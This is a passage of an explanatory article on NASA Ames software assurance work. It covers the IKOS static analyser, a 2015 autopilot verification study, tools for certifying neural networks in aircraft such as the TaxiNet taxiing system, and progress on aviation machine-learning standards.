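NASA Spinoff's *Debugging Code Is Rocket Science* says IKOS wrongly flags under 5% of code, compared with 20 to 50% for other automated analysers. The BioSentinel results support the figure for IKOS, but two of the 2014 programs had warning rates of 6 and 9%. The 20 to 50% range appears to come from the 2014 paper, which applies it only to PolySpace, based on the team's trials a decade earlier. That range also includes warnings about real errors. Its upper end is doubtful even for PolySpace, since Venet and Brat had reported a precision of around 80% across a variety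 of NASA programs, which implies warnings of about 20%. The comparison therefore does not show how IKOS ranks against current tools.

### Use and maintenance

Brat argues for using such a tool throughout development because, as he told NASA Spinoff, the cost of catching and fixing an error grows exponentially with each phase. According to his tutorial, 80 to 90% of faults are introduced in the early phases, but about 96% are found in the later ones. In 2003, NASA estimated that a single error could cost from thousands of dollars during development to millions during a mission.

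Troupe, a project for a swarm of rovers, followed this advice and ran IKOS automatically each time it built its software. One application took more than an hour to analyse, so the project switched to analysing it weekly. NASA Spinoff's statement that IKOS can review millions of lines in a few minutes is therefore hard to accept as a general rule.

NASA Spinoff reported more than 1,200 downloads of IKOS since 2013 and listed controllers for industrial machines, such as balers, as one use outside aerospace. IKOS had 2,036 stars on GitHub in October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, and about 3,200 by August 2026, according to NASA's GitHub page. Developers can use stars to bookmark projects, so the counts measure interest more than use.

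By 2024, development of IKOS had slowed to maintenance. The release notes from NASA (2024) list three releases that year, all small repairs that together added a net 34 lines to the project. The last, version 3.5, came out in December and still needed LLVM 14, which IKOS had adopted two years before.

Because of that dependence, *Please remove llvm-toolchain-14 for Resolute* (Inggs, 2026) listed IKOS in March 2026 among the packages affected by a plan to remove LLVM 14 from the next version of Ubuntu, a widely used form of Linux. Aaltonen (2026) marked the IKOS part of the request as complete the next day, which probably means that Ubuntu dropped the package. Debian's *ikos* page still offered version 3.5 in May, but only in the distribution's "unstable" branch.

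## Assuring autonomous aircraft and machine learning

IKOS can show that a program never writes outside an array, but not that the program does the right thing. For a neural network, the second is harder to show. A neural network is a long calculation whose numbers, called parameters, come from training on examples. Even if the code that runs the calculation has no errors, the network may still misidentify a shadow as the edge of a taxiway.

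To certify airborne software under the DO-178C guidance, a developer traces each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results. These links also show that all the code has a purpose. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains why this doesn't work for neural networks. Training automatically sets a network's parameters, of which there may be millions, and none corresponds to a requirement. The reliability standard is also very high, since a catastrophic failure should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

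### The 2015 autopilot study

Brat worked on conventional aircraft software before turning to this problem. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) tried formal verification on the controls of a simulated airliner. The six authors appear in alphabetical order, so Brat's name coming first does not indicate his share of the work. The title page gives his affiliation as Carnegie Mellon, which suggests that he became a NASA employee no earlier than about 2015.

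NASA's Langley Research Center had built the simulation, the Transport Class Model, from about 5,700 blocks in Simulink, a program in which engineers draw control systems as diagrams. The Ames team had not worked on the model before, so they were in a position similar to an outside certifier's.

The model had no written requirements. NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center chose relevant rules from the US regulations for airliners, and the team started from 88 requirements for guidance, navigation and control. The team then used Boeing 737 training manuals to help define 20 properties of the guidance system. One of these, G-120, requires the system to climb at a defined rate, "limited by minimum and maximum engine performance and airspeeds".

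This could mean either that the aircraft must always climb on command, but more slowly if the engines can't manage the full rate, or that the system may ignore commands beyond the engines' capability. The team consulted its aerospace expert and chose the first reading. It then separated the controls from the physics. The proof would show only that the controller sends a command in the right direction, such as pitching up when the climb is too shallow. The team assumed that the aircraft would then climb more steeply, which the experts confirmed but nobody proved.

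The team translated the model for PKind, a model checker that uses k-induction. PKind proves that a property always holds by checking that it holds for the first k steps of every run, and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next. A true property can fail the second check, because the sequences checked can include some that the system can never produce. PKind proved 11 properties directly, in about two seconds each. It could not prove six others, including G-120, within five hours.

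The team split the proofs of those six into parts. For G-120, it used four properties of three components: the mode logic (which decides which controllers are active), the altitude controller, and the controller for the angle of climb or descent.

- If the pilot selects angle control and leaves the stick alone, the mode logic activates the angle controller.
- If the pilot has not selected altitude control, the mode logic keeps the altitude controller inactive.
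- An inactive altitude controller outputs zero.
- An active angle controller raises the pitch command when the climb is too shallow and lowers it when the climb is too steep.

The angle controller receives the sum of the angle the pilot selected and the altitude controller's output. That output is zero, so the angle controller receives the selected angle unchanged and steers towards it. The published proof covers selected angles between 1 and 10, presumably in degrees. It has no separate term for engine performance or airspeed, although the range of angles may account for those limits.

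The team proved 17 of the 20 properties. The other three concerned functions missing from the model, such as spoilers. One passage of the paper confuses the properties that needed a split proof with those that did not, but its table of properties and conclusions support the count of six.

The proofs apply to a corrected version of the model. In the original, the altitude controller sent commands even when switched off, and the pilot's inputs did not override the autopilot on all three axes. Both problems arose because the simulation was incomplete, so they are not evidence of faults in a real autopilot.

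The work took about three person-months. The main obstacle was deciding what to prove. Stating the properties and the physical assumptions took 1.25 person-months, while running the proofs took only 0.2.

### From past incidents to formal requirements

Ten years later, at the end of NASA's work on complex autonomous systems, Brat presented tools his colleagues had built for the whole development process, including that early stage.

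| Tool | Researchers | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIKA and fmdtools | Hannah Walsh, Sequoia Andrade, Daniel Hulse, Lukman Irshad | Records of past incidents; a model of the design | Hazards to consider; simulated effects of faults |
| FRET | Anastasia Mavridou, Andreas Katis | Requirements in restricted English | Logical formulas, consistency checks, test scenarios |
| SafeDNN | Divya Gopinath, Corina Păsăreanu | A trained neural network | Rules about when its answers are reliable |
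| AdaStress | Adrian Agogino, Rory Lipkis | A simulator and a definition of failure | The likeliest path to a failure |
| Ogma, with Copilot | Ivan Perez | Formal requirements | Runtime monitors |
| AdvoCATE | Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai, Irfan Šljivo | Hazards, safeguards and evidence | An assurance case |

Ames researchers tried several of their tools on TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental camera system for steering an aircraft along a taxiway.

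The developer would first need a list of hazards. MIKA might find reports of aircraft that left the taxiway in heavy rain, but it is less useful for failures peculiar to machine learning. In his 2021 talk on European guidance, Brat pointed out that the group's text-mining work relied on safety reports, which did not exist for AI systems. He also listed as open questions what counts as a failure of a machine-learning component and how to represent one. Simulating the effects of such failures in fmdtools would require answers to both.

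Next come the requirements. In FRET, the developer might write that in taxi mode the aircraft shall always stay within 8 metres of the centreline. FRET would turn this into a formula such as

G (taxi → |d| ≤ 8),

where d is the distance from the centreline in metres and G means "at every moment". FRET can also check whether any system could meet all the requirements at once, whatever its surroundings do. The 2015 study had run into a conflict that such a check might expose. One property required the angle controller to engage whenever the pilot selected it, and another required it to give way to the altitude controller near the target altitude.

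A requirement containing "always" is too strict for a network that is sometimes wrong. In 2021 FRET could not express probabilities, and Brat called this a gap. By 2025 developers could write probabilistic requirements in FRET.

### The taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet's camera faces forward from the right wing, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The network estimates the aircraft's position from each image, and a conventional controller uses the estimate to steer. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, including Gopinath but not Brat, analysed the whole system in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023).

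Nobody can write down every image the camera might take, so the researchers replaced the camera and network with measured error rates. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted its answers in a confusion matrix, which sets the true value against the estimate. For the direction in which the aircraft was pointing, they got:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
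|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The aircraft was pointing straight in 7,035 images, of which the network classified 4,748 (67.5%) as straight, 30.4% as left and 2.1% as right. The researchers tabulated the same kind of rates for distance from the centreline. They combined both sets of rates with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely the aircraft was to be more than 8 metres from the centreline, and how likely it was to point more than 35 degrees away from it.

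If the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight, the published rates imply that the controller has a 61% chance of keeping it straight, a 27% chance of turning it right and a 12% chance of turning it left. Most of the right turns happen because the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is pointing left.

After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. The controller then has a 3.7% chance of turning it right again, which the model counts as exceeding 35 degrees. Multiplying 27% by 3.7% gives about 1%. Two left turns in a row add almost nothing, because the network never classified left as right.

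The model is too coarse to show that a real aircraft would have a 1% chance of failure after two decisions, a rate that would be alarming. It puts all rightward headings in one class, so a second right turn counts as a failure however small the angle.

The researchers then added a check on each image using Prophecy, a SafeDNN method that links patterns in a network's internal values to its answers. When an image produced a pattern associated with large errors, the system would reject it and take another. The check accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, and accuracy on heading rose from 70% for all images to 76% for those accepted. In the two-step example, the chance of failure fell from about 1% to 0.4%.

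Durand and colleagues doubt that certification should involve looking inside networks, because there are too many designs and they change too fast. They would instead estimate the probability of failure using carefully chosen test cases. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because the confusion matrix is computed only from the network's outputs, and only the check on images uses its internal values.

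### When the error rates change

The result holds only if the network's error rates in operation match those on the test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and leave relaxing it to future work. Rain, low sun or an unfamiliar airport could change the error rates.

In 2021, Brat cautioned that a network appears more accurate than it is when neighbouring video frames, which are almost identical, are split between training and testing. The Ames researchers therefore divided their videos into blocks and discarded the frames at the edges of each test block. They also expected images in operation to differ from those in training, so they made test sets increasingly different from the training data and measured how quickly accuracy fell.

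The network made no left-for-right errors in 2,101 images, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700 at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system but left out errors that never appeared in the data. The calculation was also too slow to get beyond a time horizon of four steps within two hours.

Another weakness is that the model treats each estimate as independent of the last, although whatever causes an error in one image will probably still be there in the next. It also treats retakes of a rejected image as independent. By that assumption, with 17.9% of images rejected and a limit of ten attempts, the system would give up about three times in 100 million, but in fog all ten attempts might fail.

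Simulation can help find such conditions. AdaStress uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to steer a simulation towards its most likely failure. Durand and colleagues note that the method suits systems that make a series of decisions, as in taxiing, but that nobody had extended it to networks that process single images. Failures may also exist that the search doesn't find.

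The main response to changing error rates is to monitor the system in operation. *AI/ML Assurance*, a set of slides by Brat, Ellis and Brandt from February 2024, describes three steps: understand the machine-learning component, enforce safe limits with rigorously assured runtime monitors, and make a safety argument for the whole system. The monitor can work without information about how the network works. On a taxiway, it could compare the aircraft's position with the 8-metre limit and trigger the brakes before the aircraft exceeds it. It would need a separate source for the position, such as satellite navigation, because a monitor that used the camera's estimate would share the camera's errors.

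Ogma helps turn requirements from FRET into monitors, and Copilot generates their C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves the generated code matches the monitor's specification. A team at Langley flew drones with monitors checked in this way. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. Randomised tests and measurements, rather than proof, provided the evidence that the monitors would not crash or run out of time or memory.

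### The assurance case and its users

AdvoCATE brings hazards, safeguards and evidence together in an assurance case. In an example from Brat's 2025 slides, a drone meets a light aircraft. The initial entry lists a near collision as hazardous and probable. After the developer adds safeguards, including a system that detects and avoids other aircraft, the severity stays the same but the likelihood is lower. The developer then has to justify that reduction with evidence in the assurance case. Ames demonstrated AdvoCATE on a centreline-following system in March 2021, and later extended it so developers could update a case with operational data.

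Neither the tools nor the assurance case determines how much evidence is enough. The 2024 slides included a plan to produce a preliminary certification process that year. A milestone report from May (NASA, 2024) mainly lists the evidence needed for machine-learnt components and adds preliminary suggestions.

The information about who uses the tools comes from NASA itself. Brat's slides list Boeing, General Electric (GE), Lockheed and the European physics laboratory CERN, among many others, under the heading "Impact". The most specific claim is that GE built AdaStress into its own testing tools. Other entries are weaker. For Drishti, an assistant for preparing certification reviews, the slides list only "interest from GE". The list is therefore better evidence of contact with industry than of routine use.

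### Brat's views on autonomy

Brat's clearest public statements are about how much checking a system needs, and he has said little about AI in general. "The higher the criticality of the mission, the stricter the standards," he told GrammaTech. He defined criticality by how bad it would be to lose the mission and whether people could be hurt. New code for the space station ranks high, and code for a miniature satellite ranks low. He advised developers annoyed by the process to be patient.

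In the same interview, he said there was always a tendency to introduce more autonomy, "but that's being done slowly". He expected more of it in missions to Mars, where people cannot yet go. He was describing spaceflight, not necessarily arguing that aviation should go slowly.

Brat and colleagues are more direct about aviation in their 2024 slides, where they predict that safety-critical systems will make little use of AI until developers can show that it is safe enough. They argue that without a way to assure these components, development costs too much, adoption is delayed and the risks remain unknown. Ellis and Brandt share the prediction, but it fits Brat's 2025 talk, in which he stressed that the group had targeted "every stage" of development, a more modest claim than having solved the problems at each stage. His 2024 conference panel on trusted autonomy shows his interest in the subject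 but adds no published statement of his views.

### The SAE G-34 standard

Certifying machine learning also requires a standard that regulators accept. The G-34 committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, has worked on one since 2019 with a group from EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe. Brat's slides list Pai as his group's researcher on this effort. The group took part in meetings, supported colleagues at the US Federal Aviation Administration and contributed research on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the taxiing aircraft, this research would help define where its measured error rates can be expected to apply.

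Pai (2023) explained in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* that the first issue of the standard would cover only supervised, offline learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it enters service. The aim was for regulators to accept the standard as a way to comply with their rules.

The standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is late. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A supplementary report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

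European regulation is also unfinished. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, which refer to the draft standard. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA's June 2026 concept paper extends to advanced automation in which a person may be remote or absent, but it is guidance rather than a rule.
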